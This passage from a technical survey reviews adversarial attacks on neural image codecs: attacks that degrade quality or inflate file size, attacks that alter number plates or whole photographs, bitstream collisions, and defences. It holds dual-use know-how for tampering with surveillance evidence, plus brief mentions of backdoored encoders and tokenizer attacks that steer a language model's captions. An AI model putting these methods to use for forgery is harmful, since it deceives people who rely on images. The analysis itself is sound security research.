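The same research group then built a larger public benchmark, *NIC-RobustBench* (Bychkov, Abud and colleagues, 2026). It covers ten types of codec in 47 variants, eight attacks and five collections of pictures, and the calculations took about 25,000 hours on graphics processors. It also offers six definitions of what the attacker tries to maximise, called objectives. The two that matter most here are Chen and Ma's, which is the distance between the clean and the adversarial reconstruction, and the one the benchmark uses for most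 of its comparisons, which is the distance between the adversarial image and its own reconstruction.

The next table shows some results for both objectives. The score is the drop in VMAF, a quality measure from Netflix that runs from 0 to 100 and follows human judgement fairly well. Like the PSNR drop, the VMAF drop is the similarity between the inputs minus the similarity between the reconstructions.

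| Codec | VMAF drop, distance from own input | VMAF drop, distance between reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| MBT-2018 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| Ballé2018 (hyperprior) | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| Cheng2020 with attention | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| JPEG AI 7.1, high configuration | 7.7 | 10.4 |
| JPEG AI 7.1, base configuration | 9.7 | 12.0 |
| ELIC | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| Cheng2020 without attention | 13.1 | 16.0 |
| HiFiC | 15.6 | 23.3 |
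| CDC | 40.1 | 45.8 |

Small, older codecs did best (MBT-2018 is the design listed earlier as Minnen), JPEG AI was in the middle, and the generative codecs did worst. JPEG AI's high configuration did better than its base configuration, the reverse of the 2024 result. But the PSNR of the high configuration's top-quality model fell by 5.6 dB, compared with 0.8 dB for its base counterpart. The order of the two configurations therefore depends on the version, the quality level and the measure.

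Bychkov and colleagues offer two explanations for the ranking. Across all the variants, larger networks were more vulnerable, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between size and attack success. They also argue that a generative decoder depends on a latent description of the whole picture, so a small shift in that description can alter the whole picture at once. The two effects are hard to separate because the generative codecs are often the large ones. When the researchers compared a generative and an ordinary codec with similar numbers of weights, the generative one was more vulnerable. Neither explanation fits neatly with Wu and colleagues' view that IGDN is to blame, since Ballé2018 and MBT-2018 both contain IGDN layers and were among the most resistant codecs in Bychkov's tests.

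The benchmark's PSNR figures look much milder than Chen and Ma's. For MBT-2018 the average drop was negative, between −1.4 and −2.9 dB, so the codec weakened the perturbation. Even Chen and Ma's attack gave about −3 to −4 dB on most variants of Ballé2018, where they had reported +11.38 dB. The choice of objective probably explains much of the gap. An attacker can increase the distance between a picture and its own reconstruction by adding fine noise that the codec discards. The reconstruction then hardly changes, and the PSNR drop is negative. With Chen and Ma's objective instead, the VMAF drop was larger for every codec in the benchmark.

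The averages also obscure large differences between attacks and between pictures. One attack, MADC, produced PSNR drops of 13 to 36 dB on every codec but barely affected structural similarity, so it probably magnified a minute perturbation into one that was still small. For one JPEG AI model, MADC gave a drop of 17.9 dB, while eight other attack variants gave negative drops. On the highest-quality model of Cheng2020 without attention, Chen and Ma's attack caused an average drop of 10.0 dB with a spread of 9.8, so some pictures were badly damaged and others were almost unharmed.

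A poor score in such tests proves that a codec is vulnerable, but a good score means only that these attacks, with these settings, did no worse damage. With that reservation, MBT-2018, Ballé2018 and the attention version of Cheng2020 are the best candidates for resisting damage to picture quality. Attention, which lets a network weigh some parts of the picture more heavily than others, may not be what protects Cheng2020, since Chen and Ma list it among the components of the version they damaged so badly.

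Surveillance systems often pass decoded pictures to other software, so Bychkov and colleagues also measured the effect on object detection. They used the detector's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false alarms. It changed by less than 0.05 in either direction for 33 of the 38 codec variants in their results, although they describe the effect as significant. The largest drop was 0.17, for the highest-bitrate version of QRes-VAE. The test did not include JPEG AI.

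### Perturbations hidden in fine detail

A limit on mean squared error is a crude way to keep a change invisible, because people notice some patterns more easily than others. Sui and colleagues used the DCT, the transform used in JPEG, to split the perturbation into coarse and fine patterns. They added a penalty meant to keep the coarse half unchanged and push the perturbation into edges and texture. On Cheng2020, with changes limited to 32 brightness steps per pixel, this raised the MS-SSIM between clean and adversarial inputs from 0.83 to 0.91.

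The paper's adversarial inputs had an average PSNR of only 22.5 dB, which means a typical error of 19 steps. Chen and Ma could see their perturbations even at 30 dB, where the error is smaller, so the paper's description of its perturbations as almost imperceptible is doubtful. The paper's reconstructions were almost completely destroyed, at 7.5 dB.

Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues (2025), in *T-MLA*, got much closer to an invisible attack. Their method, which a journal published in 2026, works on a wavelet transform of the picture. The simplest such transform, the Haar wavelet, replaces neighbouring pixels with their averages and differences, then repeats the process on the averages. After three rounds, the picture consists of one small, coarse version and three sets of details at different scales. The attack changes each of these numbers, w, by the formula

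w′ = sign(w) · log(exp(|w|) + n)

For small n, this amounts to adding noise of size n · exp(−|w|). A detail of strength 0 receives all of the noise, and one of strength 1, the maximum at the finest scale, receives about 37% of it. Strong edges therefore change little, which preserves the structure of the picture.

The loss also differs from Chen and Ma's. The attacker sets a target PSNR for the input and another for the output. The loss grows as either PSNR moves away from its target, and it includes a small penalty on the total noise. "Targeted" in the attack's full name refers to these two quality levels, not to choosing what the picture shows.

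Kalmykov and colleagues tested three codecs on 152 photographs. The input PSNR compares the adversarial image with the original, and the output PSNR compares the adversarial reconstruction with the original.

| Codec | Ordinary pixel attack (PGD): input / output | T-MLA: input / output |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020 without attention | 40.2 / 8.9 dB | 55.8 / 25.0 dB |
| Cheng2020 with attention | 30.7 / 6.4 dB | 49.1 / 25.2 dB |
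| LIC-TCM | 34.4 / 11.0 dB | 54.3 / 25.7 dB |

PGD is the iterative sign method with a random starting point. It left far worse pictures than T-MLA, so a fairer comparison is with an improved PGD that, like T-MLA, brought Cheng2020 down to about 25 dB. The improved version needed an input change of 42.1 dB, so T-MLA did similar damage with about 24 times less squared error. In Sui and colleagues' tests, a codec of this design returned clean pictures at roughly 33 dB, so ordinary compression would account for only a small part of the loss at 25 dB.

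At 55.8 dB, the typical change to a pixel is about 0.4 of a brightness step. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, and rounding to them adds a typical error of about 0.3 of a step, almost as much as the perturbation. The published algorithm does not round the perturbed picture before sending it to the codec, so an attacker who has to deliver an ordinary image file might need a stronger perturbation. Chen and Ma's perturbation, at two or three steps, is large enough to survive rounding.

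T-MLA is also slow. Attacking Cheng2020 takes about 20 minutes per photograph on a data-centre processor. The attack works best on smooth pictures. Kodak photographs with less texture lost more visual information, with a correlation of about −0.6 between texture and loss for two of the codecs. Over the two larger collections, the correlation was only −0.24, so smoothness is at most part of the explanation.

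### Making the file larger

The same search can target file size. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* notes that an attack on a codec may target distortion, bitrate or both. Liu and colleagues asked whether an attacker could fill a device's storage or block its connection with pictures that look normal but compress badly. They could not take a gradient through the actual file length, so they maximised the codec's estimate of it, the sum of −log₂ *p* over the latent and the hyperprior's summary. A typical pixel could change by up to seven steps.

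They attacked six codecs at six quality levels on the Kodak photographs. Files grew most for the codec with both a hyperprior and a context model, which predicts each latent value from its already decoded neighbours. At the lowest quality, that codec's files grew 56-fold on average. Files from the simplest codec, which has neither component, grew only by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. In most cases the reconstruction lost little quality, so a viewer would see no reason for the huge file.

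These codecs save bits by predicting which latent values are likely. An adversarial image makes the file larger because it produces values to which the codec assigns very low probability, and those take many bits to encode. Wu and colleagues confirmed the hyperprior's role by replacing parts of the attacked calculation with values from the clean picture. For Minnen2018, the design whose file grew 56-fold, clean hyperprior values reduced the file from 13.7 to 0.84 bits per pixel, while clean context values made no difference.

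A model's resistance to attacks on picture quality is a poor guide to its resistance to attacks on file size. In Wu and colleagues' tests, STF had the least distortion but the largest growth in file size, at 12.5 extra bits per pixel on average, while Ballé2016 had the most distortion and the smallest growth. Bychkov and colleagues found the same split in MBT-2018, which was among the best at preserving quality and the worst at keeping files small. Attacks on quality also tend to enlarge files as a side effect. In Chen and Ma's tests, files usually grew by between 4% and 18%, but those from the squared-error version of Cheng2020 more than doubled in size.

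## Can an attacker choose what the decoded picture shows?

An attacker who has a codec's weights can, to some extent, choose what the decoded picture shows. Researchers have turned one handwritten digit into another, altered number plates in street scenes and, in 2026, replaced whole photographs with different ones. Bigger replacements need bigger changes to the input, and the whole-photograph attacks probably leave the input visibly noisy.

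### One picture sent, another received

The idea is older than most neural codecs. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) attacked autoencoders. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. One compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds the picture from them. A neural codec is essentially an autoencoder with rounding and entropy coding added.

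In their scenario, two people save bandwidth by sharing an autoencoder and sending each other only the latents. The attacker cannot alter what they send, but has a copy of the networks and puts a doctored picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender forwards the picture, and the receiver's decoded version shows a request to pay money into the attacker's account. The same thing could happen to one person who stores a file this way and opens it later. Kos and colleagues also mention that a surveillance system that stores its video this way before analysing it might analyse whatever the attacker wanted to show.

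Their attacks all look for an altered picture x* that minimises the same kind of sum:

λ · L(x, x*) + G(x*)

The first term keeps x* close to the original x, and G measures how far the attack still is from its goal. They tried three versions of G. The classifier attack trains a small network to read digits from the latent, then changes the picture until that network reports the chosen digit. The output attack compares the decoded picture with the decoded target. The latent attack compares the two latents and never needs the decoder:

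G(x*) = ‖E(x*) − E(target)‖

E is the encoder. If the two latents match, the decoder must produce the same picture from both. Skipping the decoder also saves time. The latent attack took 236 seconds for 1,000 handwritten digits, compared with 734 for the output attack. *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) extends this idea to finding two different pictures that compress to the same file.

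On handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, the latent attack made almost every digit decode as a zero. The classifier attack fooled its own classifier nearly every time, but many of the decoded pictures did not show the chosen digit, and none showed a 4 when that was the target. Fooling software that reads a latent is therefore easier than changing what a person sees in the decoded picture.

The choice of target also mattered. When Kos and colleagues aimed at the latent of one randomly chosen 8, their automatic check never detected an 8 in the output. Aiming at the average latent of all the 8s in the training set succeeded between 12% and 100% of the time, depending on the original digit.

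Photographs of house numbers were harder. About 85 of 100 decoded as convincing zeros under the latent attack, but only about five did under the output attack. Some of those successes are doubtful, because in a sample of 12 altered inputs, two already looked like zeros before compression and two more could pass for either digit. With celebrity faces of 64 by 64 pixels, most decoded pictures resembled the chosen face well, and the output attack did better than the latent attack.

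All of these perturbations were clearly visible. The typical change to a pixel was about 27 brightness steps out of 255 for the handwritten digits under the latent attack, 13 for the house numbers and 22 for the faces. Random noise of similar strength did not significantly change the decoded digits.

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle reached a more pessimistic conclusion at about the same time in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016). They picked 25 random pairs of source and target pictures and attacked each pair at 100 different strengths. Perturbations as small as those that fool image classifiers left the decoded pictures essentially unchanged. As the perturbation grew, the output moved towards the target roughly in proportion. When they tried to match the decoded picture to the target directly, they only blurred it, but Kos and colleagues found that direct matching worked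 as well as latent matching on handwritten digits.

Tabacof and colleagues also explained why classifiers seem much easier to fool. A classifier's internal scores also shift in proportion to the perturbation, but its last layer turns them into probabilities, where a modest shift can change the answer. An autoencoder has no such layer, so the attacker has to make the whole decoded picture resemble the target.

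These early autoencoders were probably easier to attack in this way than a codec for photographs. The one Kos and colleagues used for handwritten digits compressed 784 pixels into 50 numbers and was trained only on digits, so even a wrong latent was likely to decode as something like a digit. JPEG AI keeps about one latent number per pixel and has to reproduce almost any scene. A partly successful attack on such a codec is probably less likely to produce a clean picture of something else.

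### Changing one part of a photograph

Chen and Ma applied the idea to real neural codecs in a supplement to their study. They kept the first branch of their loss, which shrinks the perturbation whenever it exceeds the limit. They changed the second branch to minimise the distance to the reconstruction of a target picture, instead of maximising the distance from the clean reconstruction. On handwritten digits compressed with Ballé and colleagues' 2018 codec, the decoded pictures looked closer to the target than to the original digit, both for models trained for squared error and for those trained for MS-SSIM.

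They thought this loss would be difficult to apply directly to most real photographs, which are larger and contain many separate objects. But an attacker rarely needs to change everything, so they marked out a target region, such as a number plate, and gave the background a separate weight, λ. While the perturbation in the region is over the limit, the attack minimises

(perturbation in the region) + λ · (perturbation in the background)

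Once it is below the limit, the attack minimises

(distance to the target in the region) + λ · (distance to the target in the background)

The target has the same background as the original, so the second expression penalises damage outside the region. An infinite λ prevents any change to the background. A smaller λ works better because each decoded pixel depends on a wide patch of the input, so noise around a number plate can help change the plate.

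Chen and Ma tested this on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes filmed in 50 cities, with λ set to 0.1. They replaced the digits on number plates with ones closer to their chosen target, in patches of 240 by 240 pixels and, in an earlier version of the paper, also at half that size. They report a handful of example pictures and no success rate, so we know that the attack can work but not how often. Their experiment is still the closest to what someone tampering with evidence would want to do.

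### Why the usual attack stalls on a whole photograph

Attackers could not replace an entire photograph until May 2026. *Control Your View* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why and offers a way to do it. The method starts from projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack compared with T-MLA earlier, and uses it to bring the decoded picture closer to the target. PGD uses a fixed step size α and keeps every pixel value within ε of the original.

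PGD works nearly perfectly against classifiers, but a codec is unusual because its output is almost a copy of its input. Liang and colleagues write this as

f(x) = x + η

where f is the whole codec and η is its small error. To bring the output closer to the target, the attack follows the slope of f. If the codec simply copied its input, the best direction would be the plain difference between the target and the source:

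gradient ≈ target − source

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.30 in the source and 0.70 in the target, and ε is 0.08. PGD can push the pixel only to 0.38. The codec copies it, so the decoded pixel is also about 0.38, still far from 0.70. Across the whole picture, the result is the source with a faint copy of the target on top. Liang and colleagues call this input the lazy example.

Their identity region is the set of inputs that the codec copies well, meaning that the error η is much smaller than the difference between source and target. All other inputs belong to the amplification region. A successful attack must end in the amplification region, because in the identity region the output can differ from the source only by the small perturbation plus the small error. This proof follows almost directly from the definitions. Only experiments can show whether the amplification region comes within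 ε of any particular photograph.

The formula for the gradient is also an approximation. A small error can still change quickly from one input to the next, and then the slope of f would differ from that of a plain copy. To check the theory, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the perturbation and the lazy one during the search. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

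For one pair of pictures on a codec called LALIC, with ε at 0.08 and α at 0.01, the search went through three stages:

- **Lazying:** similarity rose to 0.822 by step 17, as PGD built the ghost image.
- **Oscillating:** the search hovered around the ghost image, and similarity was still 0.782 at step 93.
- **Refining:** similarity fell to 0.272 by step 300 and 0.207 by step 500, which suggests that the search had entered the amplification region and found a different kind of perturbation.

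With α at 0.005, similarity reached 0.818 and was still 0.741 after 500 steps, so the search never really left the ghost image. With α at 0.001, it did even worse. Small steps explore too little around the lazy example to find a way out. Large steps find one, but the amplification region is so narrow that they keep overshooting good positions and can throw the search out of the region again. With α held at 0.01, the search got out but still produced a poor copy of the target.

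The remedy is to start with large steps and shrink them. Liang and colleagues halve the step size, α, after each fifth of the search. A 500-step attack that starts at 0.01 takes 100 steps at that size, 100 at 0.005, and so on down to 0.000625. In a separate test on all four of their codecs, halving the step size brought the output about 3 to 4 dB closer to the target than keeping it constant. The result still depends on the random starting point, because some starting points lead the search to places near the lazy example that it doesn't escape.

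### How good the replacements are

The main experiments used the 24 Kodak photographs, which are 768 by 512 pixels, landscape or portrait. One photograph of each orientation served as the target and the other 22 as sources. The codecs were LALIC and DCAE from 2025, CCA from 2024 and HiFi-VRIC from 2022. The table shows how similar the decoded picture was to the target in the longest searches at ε = 0.10. The file sizes in the table come from a separate test at ε = 0.08.

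| Codec | Steps | PSNR to the target, ε = 0.10 | Bits per pixel, clean | Bits per pixel, attacked, ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LALIC | 1,500 | 23.2 dB | 0.111 | 2.615 |
| HiFi-VRIC | 5,000 | 21.9 dB | 1.030 | not finished in 300 seconds |
| DCAE | 40,000 | 20.1 dB | 0.106 | 0.986 |
| CCA | 40,000 | 18.3 dB | 0.720 | 4.612 |

A ghost image alone could raise these PSNR values to as much as 16.5 dB without exploiting any weakness in the codec. When light JPEG compression ahead of the codec made the attack fail, the decoded pictures scored about 12 dB against the target, so unrelated photographs in this set differ by roughly 0.25 per pixel. If a codec copied its input perfectly, an attacker could reduce that difference by at most 0.10, to 0.15, which corresponds to 16.5 dB.

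All four codecs exceeded that mark, LALIC by almost 7 dB and CCA by less than 2. At 23.2 dB the typical pixel is about 18 brightness steps from the target, and at 18.3 dB about 31. Liang and colleagues also compared the pictures by content using CLIP, a neural network, which gave similarities of 0.68 to 0.84 for successful attacks and 0.52 to 0.58 for those that JPEG had defeated. A viewer would probably recognise the chosen scene, at least on the better codecs, but would also see that the picture was damaged. The results therefore fall short of the paper's scenario, in which neither the sender nor the receiver notices anything.

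Files grew about 6-fold for CCA, 9-fold for DCAE and 24-fold for LALIC. With LALIC, a Kodak photograph would go from about 5 kilobytes to about 129. Improbable latent values caused the growth, as they do in attacks on file size. A file that large is a possible warning sign. HiFi-VRIC's encoder could not finish within the 300 seconds allowed, so its similarity scores presumably come from running the networks without producing a complete file.

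The attack also takes a lot of computation. Replacing a photograph generally takes thousands or tens of thousands of steps, whereas untargeted attacks usually succeed within tens or hundreds because they only have to reach the amplification region. Liang and colleagues say that attacking a single picture can take almost as much computation as training a small model. For DCAE, extra steps hardly helped when ε was too small.

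### How visible the altered input is

Liang and colleagues describe the attack as stealthy, but their similarity scores compare the decoded picture with the target and not the altered input with the clean one. The limit itself gives a rough answer. If every pixel changes by the full ε, the PSNR between the two inputs is

PSNR = −20 · log₁₀(ε)

With ε = 0.08, a pixel can change by up to about 20 brightness steps. In the worst case, where every pixel changes by the full ε, the PSNR is 24.4 dB for ε = 0.06, 21.9 dB for 0.08 and 20 dB for 0.10. Some pixels may change by less. If the changes were spread evenly between −0.08 and +0.08, as they are at the random start, the PSNR would be 26.7 dB. Chen and Ma could already see their perturbations at 30 dB.

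The perturbation, at 21.9 dB, has 64 times the squared error of Chen and Ma's usual one. The wavelet attack by Kalmykov and colleagues kept its inputs above 49 dB, but it only lowered picture quality.

When the perturbation is limited to a small ε and the search runs for only a few steps, the watermark-like ghost of the target is easier to see in the altered picture. The ghost fades or disappears with a larger ε and a longer search, but the larger ε permits stronger noise. A sender who looks at the picture may therefore see either a ghost or heavy grain. Grain is less suspicious, particularly in a night-time surveillance still, where people expect it.

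Rounding the result to whole brightness steps could also undo part of the search's refinement. In the last fifth of the search, each update changes a pixel by 0.000625 or less, under a sixth of one brightness step. As with the wavelet attack, the published algorithm does not include this rounding.

### Faces, number plates and objects

Changing one digit or one face, or removing one object, may be enough to falsify evidence. A rough calculation suggests that this is much easier than producing a completely different photograph, which a forger rarely needs.

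If swapping a digit means changing 100 pixels by half the brightness range, within a patch of 240 by 240 pixels, the total squared error of that change is 100 × 0.25 = 25. A perturbation at 40 dB, spread over the patch, has a total squared error of 57,600 × 0.0001 = 5.76. The codec would have to magnify the squared error about four times, and in Chen and Ma's untargeted tests at this strength, codecs magnified it between 11 and 113 times. Replacing a whole photograph at 40 dB would require magnifying it about 600 times, far more than they measured. If the perturbation instead changes a typical pixel by 0.08 of the brightness range, the factor falls to about 10, which may be why whole-picture attacks need such strong perturbations.

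The calculation covers only the size of the change. An untargeted attack can use whatever direction the codec magnifies most, but a forger needs a particular pattern in a particular place, which the codec may not magnify. But Hofer and Böhme found that neural codecs can change digits even without an attacker, so at low bitrates a small change to the input might be enough to switch a digit from one plausible reading to another.

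A perturbation confined to a number plate would hardly affect the PSNR of the whole picture, but if each of the plate's pixels changed by 0.08, the plate would be as noisy as the inputs in the whole-picture attack.

Chen and Ma's number-plate experiment remains the most direct test of local forgery. No published experiment appears to have made a neural codec decode one person's face in a full-size photograph as another's. Kos and colleagues came closest, but they used 64-by-64 images of faces and a generic autoencoder.

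Two other papers cover attacks that require the victim to use the attacker's codec. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger* (2023) describes a tampered encoder that works normally until a picture contains a hidden pattern. In a test on 100 pairs of face images, adding the pattern removed the features that face-recognition software uses to identify people. The paper also describes an encoder whose output could make scene-labelling software mistake cars for road and vegetation for buildings. *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (2024) develops the face attack further. The face tests erase a person's identity but do not replace it with one the attacker chose.

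*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) examines whether perturbations aimed at face-matching software survive strong compression. Such a perturbation can cause errors in the software while the decoded face still looks like the right person, so the attacker has not made the codec show anything false.

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, obtained a similar effect on software that describes pictures. An image tokenizer turns a picture into a short list of codes, which a language model can read and a decoder can turn back into an image. By matching a picture's codes to those of a target picture, they made a language model write a caption the attacker chose. The decoded pictures they show come from untargeted attacks, which changed pixels by at most 4 or 8 brightness steps. Pictures from one tokenizer,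 TiTok, were badly distorted, but those from another, FlexTok, still had recognisable subjects.

Neither Chen and Ma nor Liang and colleagues tested JPEG AI. Its moderate resistance to untargeted attacks is weak evidence of how well it would resist targeted ones, because damaging the image of a number plate is a different task from making it show another number.

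## Can two different pictures produce the same compressed file?

Two visibly different pictures can compress to exactly the same file, at least in small, older neural codecs at low quality settings. Madden, Dorje and Li demonstrated these bitstream collisions in their 2025 paper, *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*. Such collisions matter whenever someone uses a compressed file, or a hash of it, to establish what the original picture was.

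### Why JPEG collisions look alike

Every lossy codec has collisions, because there are far more pictures than small files. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes 1,572,864 bits uncompressed. If a codec compressed every such picture to 10,000 bits, an average of 2^1,562,864 pictures would share each file. Most of those pictures are noise, so the count doesn't show that an attacker can find two that look like different photographs.

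In JPEG, two pictures that produce the same file must resemble each other. With a divisor of 10, every coefficient between 35 and 45 is stored as 4, so two pictures with the same file can differ by at most 10 in that coefficient. Because the DCT is orthogonal, the pixels can't differ by more in total than the coefficients do. If all the divisors were 20, two greyscale pictures with the same file would differ by at most 20 brightness steps in a typical pixel. A difference of that size could hide faint texture but couldn't swap one face for another.

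A neural codec has no such limit. The two-pixel codec described earlier stores only the average, so it produces the same file for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5).

### The masked-gradient attack

The attacker has the codec's weights, a source picture and a target picture, and tries to alter the source until its latent rounds to the same whole numbers as the target's. For example, latent values of 3.2 and 2.9 match because both round to 3. Once all the rounded numbers match, entropy coding produces the same bits, and the decoder shows the target.

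Kos and colleagues also matched latents, but they needed only a close match, since a few wrong numbers would barely change the decoded picture. A collision requires every number to match. If each of 10,000 numbers had an independent 99.9% chance of matching, all of them would match only about once in 22,000 attempts. A failed attempt at a collision can therefore still decode to a picture very similar to the target.

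Plain gradient descent tends to find a useless solution. It gradually turns the source into the target, because the simplest way to give two pictures the same latent is to make the pictures the same. For example, if the source in the two-pixel codec is (0.3, 0.3) and the target is (0.5, 0.5), gradient descent raises both source pixels equally until the source is identical to the target.

Madden and colleagues' solution, masked gradient descent, changes only some of the pixels. If only the second pixel may change, the search ends at (0.3, 0.7). The average is 0.5, so this picture compresses to the same file as the target, even though the two pictures differ. In a real codec, each latent value depends on a wide patch of pixels, so the free pixels can compensate for the fixed ones in the same way. The result is still recognisable as the source, with noise where the pixels were free to change.

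PGD and the Carlini–Wagner method, tested for comparison, produced no collisions in the main tests. Loosening PGD's limit on pixel changes raised its success rate to 5%, but the MS-SSIM between the altered picture and its source fell to 0.02, so almost nothing of the source was left.

### How often the attack worked

Madden and colleagues used faces from CelebA, everyday photographs from ImageNet and the Kodak photographs, all resized to 256 by 256 pixels. They attacked three codecs. Two were simple "factorised" codecs, which have no hyperprior. One of these uses GDN between its layers, and the other uses ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The third was Ballé and colleagues' 2018 hyperprior codec. Each search ran for up to 5,000 steps on the factorised codecs and up to 20,000 on the hyperprior codec. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the two files were identical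 in every bit.

| Quality setting | Factorised codecs: CelebA / ImageNet / Kodak | Hyperprior codec: CelebA / ImageNet / Kodak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 100% / 100% / 100% | 19% / 5% / 33% |
| 2 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 11% / 4% / 17% |
| 3 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| 4 | 32% / 94% / 92% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| 5 and above | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The attack never succeeded against JPEG. The table has one column for both factorised codecs because the paper reports identical success rates for them throughout, even at setting 4, which is surprising for two different networks.

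The hyperprior codec is probably harder to attack because its file also contains the summary of the latent, so the attacker has to match two sets of rounded numbers. If the researchers attacked each of the 24 Kodak photographs once, the results for this codec would correspond to only eight and four photographs. In the published face examples for this codec, pictures of three different people compress to the same file as one target portrait, so the success rates may depend on which targets the researchers chose.

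Higher quality settings keep more information, which leaves the attacker less freedom. Madden and colleagues argue that this helps little in practice, because their neural codecs made smaller files than JPEG only below setting 5. But their comparison uses JPEGs compressed to 0.16 bits per pixel, about 150 times smaller than the uncompressed picture. People rarely compress JPEGs that much, so a neural codec could run at a safer setting and still make smaller files than ordinary JPEGs.

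Collisions also carried over between the two factorised codecs. About 96% of the face pictures made to collide on one also collided on the other, as did about 90% of the ImageNet pictures. For a collision to carry over, every rounded number has to match on a network that the attacker did not use, so the two networks may discard much the same information. No collision carried over to or from the hyperprior codec.

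All three designs are old. The survey *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* lists the factorised design at 7 million weights, the hyperprior design at 12 million, and its most efficient codec, from 2026, at 107 million. Its figures imply that the factorised design needs roughly twice as many bits as that codec for the same quality, and the hyperprior design about 60% more. Madden and colleagues chose small networks because heavy computation may hinder adoption. They did not test JPEG AI, a generative codec or any codec with a context model.

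Later work has cited this result but has not extended it much. Liang and colleagues credit Madden and colleagues with the first bitstream collisions, but their own attack changes which picture the decoder reconstructs and does not need identical files. The closest recent experiments concern image tokenizers, and they mostly study the opposite failure, in which a small change to the picture alters its codes. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests on TiTok, which describes a picture with 128 codes, changes of at most 2 or 4 brightness steps altered most of the codes, even when the attack did not fool the software that used them. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) describes attacks designed to push a medical image's features across the boundaries between codes. No published study appears to have repeated the collision experiment on a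 current codec.

### How different the colliding pictures look

The altered pictures had an average MS-SSIM of 0.71 to 0.75 with their sources, depending on the codec, and only 0.11 to 0.18 with their targets. They still look like the source, but with plainly visible noise. Sui and colleagues' perturbed pictures scored higher, and their noise was probably still visible. The collision averages include failed attempts, so successful collisions may look somewhat better or worse.

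The paper also reports puzzling pixel distances. On the hyperprior codec at the lowest setting, the colliding face pictures were on average 1.89 away from the target. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the distance cannot exceed 1, or about 1.73 if the formula adds up the three colour channels. Either the researchers used a different scale, or some of the altered pictures contain values that an ordinary image file cannot hold.

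Saving a picture as an ordinary file rounds each pixel value and forces it into the permitted range, and either change can make an attack fail. *SparseFool* (2018) reports that forcing values into range cut the success rate of one attack on image classifiers, which made strong changes to a few pixels, to 13%. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) examined 35 attack methods and found that almost all produce fractional pixel values, so some of their pictures no longer work as attacks after rounding.

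Collisions could be especially fragile, since one latent value on the wrong side of a rounding boundary changes the compressed file. But a codec at its lowest quality setting rounds coarsely, so small errors may not change the file. An attacker could also try to repair a broken collision. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner method, describes changing one pixel at a time after pixel values are rounded until the attack works again. This never failed in the paper's tests on classifiers. Madden and colleagues report no test in which they saved the colliding pictures as ordinary files and compressed them again.

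### A limit on how far apart they can be

Madden and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why neural codecs are more exposed than JPEG. They define a contraction constant for the codec's transform *f*:

*C* = max ‖x − y‖ / ‖f(x) − f(y)‖

The maximum is over all pairs of pictures x and y. A large *C* means that *f* squeezes some very different pictures close together. Assuming that the outputs of *f* follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), they prove that the typical pixel difference between two colliding pictures is at most

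√2 · *C*

The √2 is the typical difference between two independent numbers from that distribution. The limit for a conventional codec is √2, so the neural codec's limit is *C* times as high. The assumption about the distribution prevents *C* from being lowered just by rescaling the latent values. Multiplying them all by ten would make *C* ten times smaller, but the only effect would be finer rounding and larger files.

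The theorem sets an upper limit but does not show that any pair of pictures reaches it. A codec could have an enormous *C* because of two noise patterns that no camera would record. The proof also averages over the assumed distribution, whereas an attacker picks one unusual picture. *C* is finite only if *f* never gives two different pictures the same output. An encoder that turns a picture into fewer numbers, like the brightness half of JPEG AI, cannot meet that condition, so the theorem sets no limit for it. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence than the theorem.

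A small *C* would make a codec more robust to collisions, as Madden and colleagues say, but their suggestion that a larger Lipschitz constant *L* can also do so is more doubtful. *L* is the most that *f* can magnify a difference. A transform that turns (a, b) into (2a, 0.01b), for example, has *L* = 2 and *C* = 100, and two pictures that differ only by 50 in b have outputs that differ by only 0.5. Changing the 2 to 20 makes *L* ten times larger but leaves that output difference at 0.5.

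A large *L* could also make the codec more vulnerable to the attacks described earlier, which magnify small changes. Research on classifiers has found a similar conflict. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that one can change what almost any image depicts without changing a network's internal activations. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) then found that defences against small perturbations made classifiers worse at noticing such changes. Retraining a codec to ignore small perturbations might likewise make it easier to find two pictures that it compresses to the same file, though nobody appears to have tested this. The conflict is not mathematically necessary, since JPEG's DCT has both *L* = 1 and *C* = 1.

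### The limited-precision defence

Madden and colleagues defend against the attack by running parts of the codec with less numerical precision. They tested this defence on all three codecs at the lowest quality setting by repeating the masked-gradient attack on the CelebA and ImageNet pictures. The success rate fell to zero in every case, including the factorised codecs, where it had been 100%.

Lower precision presumably works as a defence by making collisions harder to find. Rounding inside the network removes the smooth slope that gradient descent needs, so the attacker can't easily make the final small adjustments. The defence can't work by removing collisions, because coarser arithmetic gives the encoder fewer possible outputs and, if anything, makes more pictures share a file.

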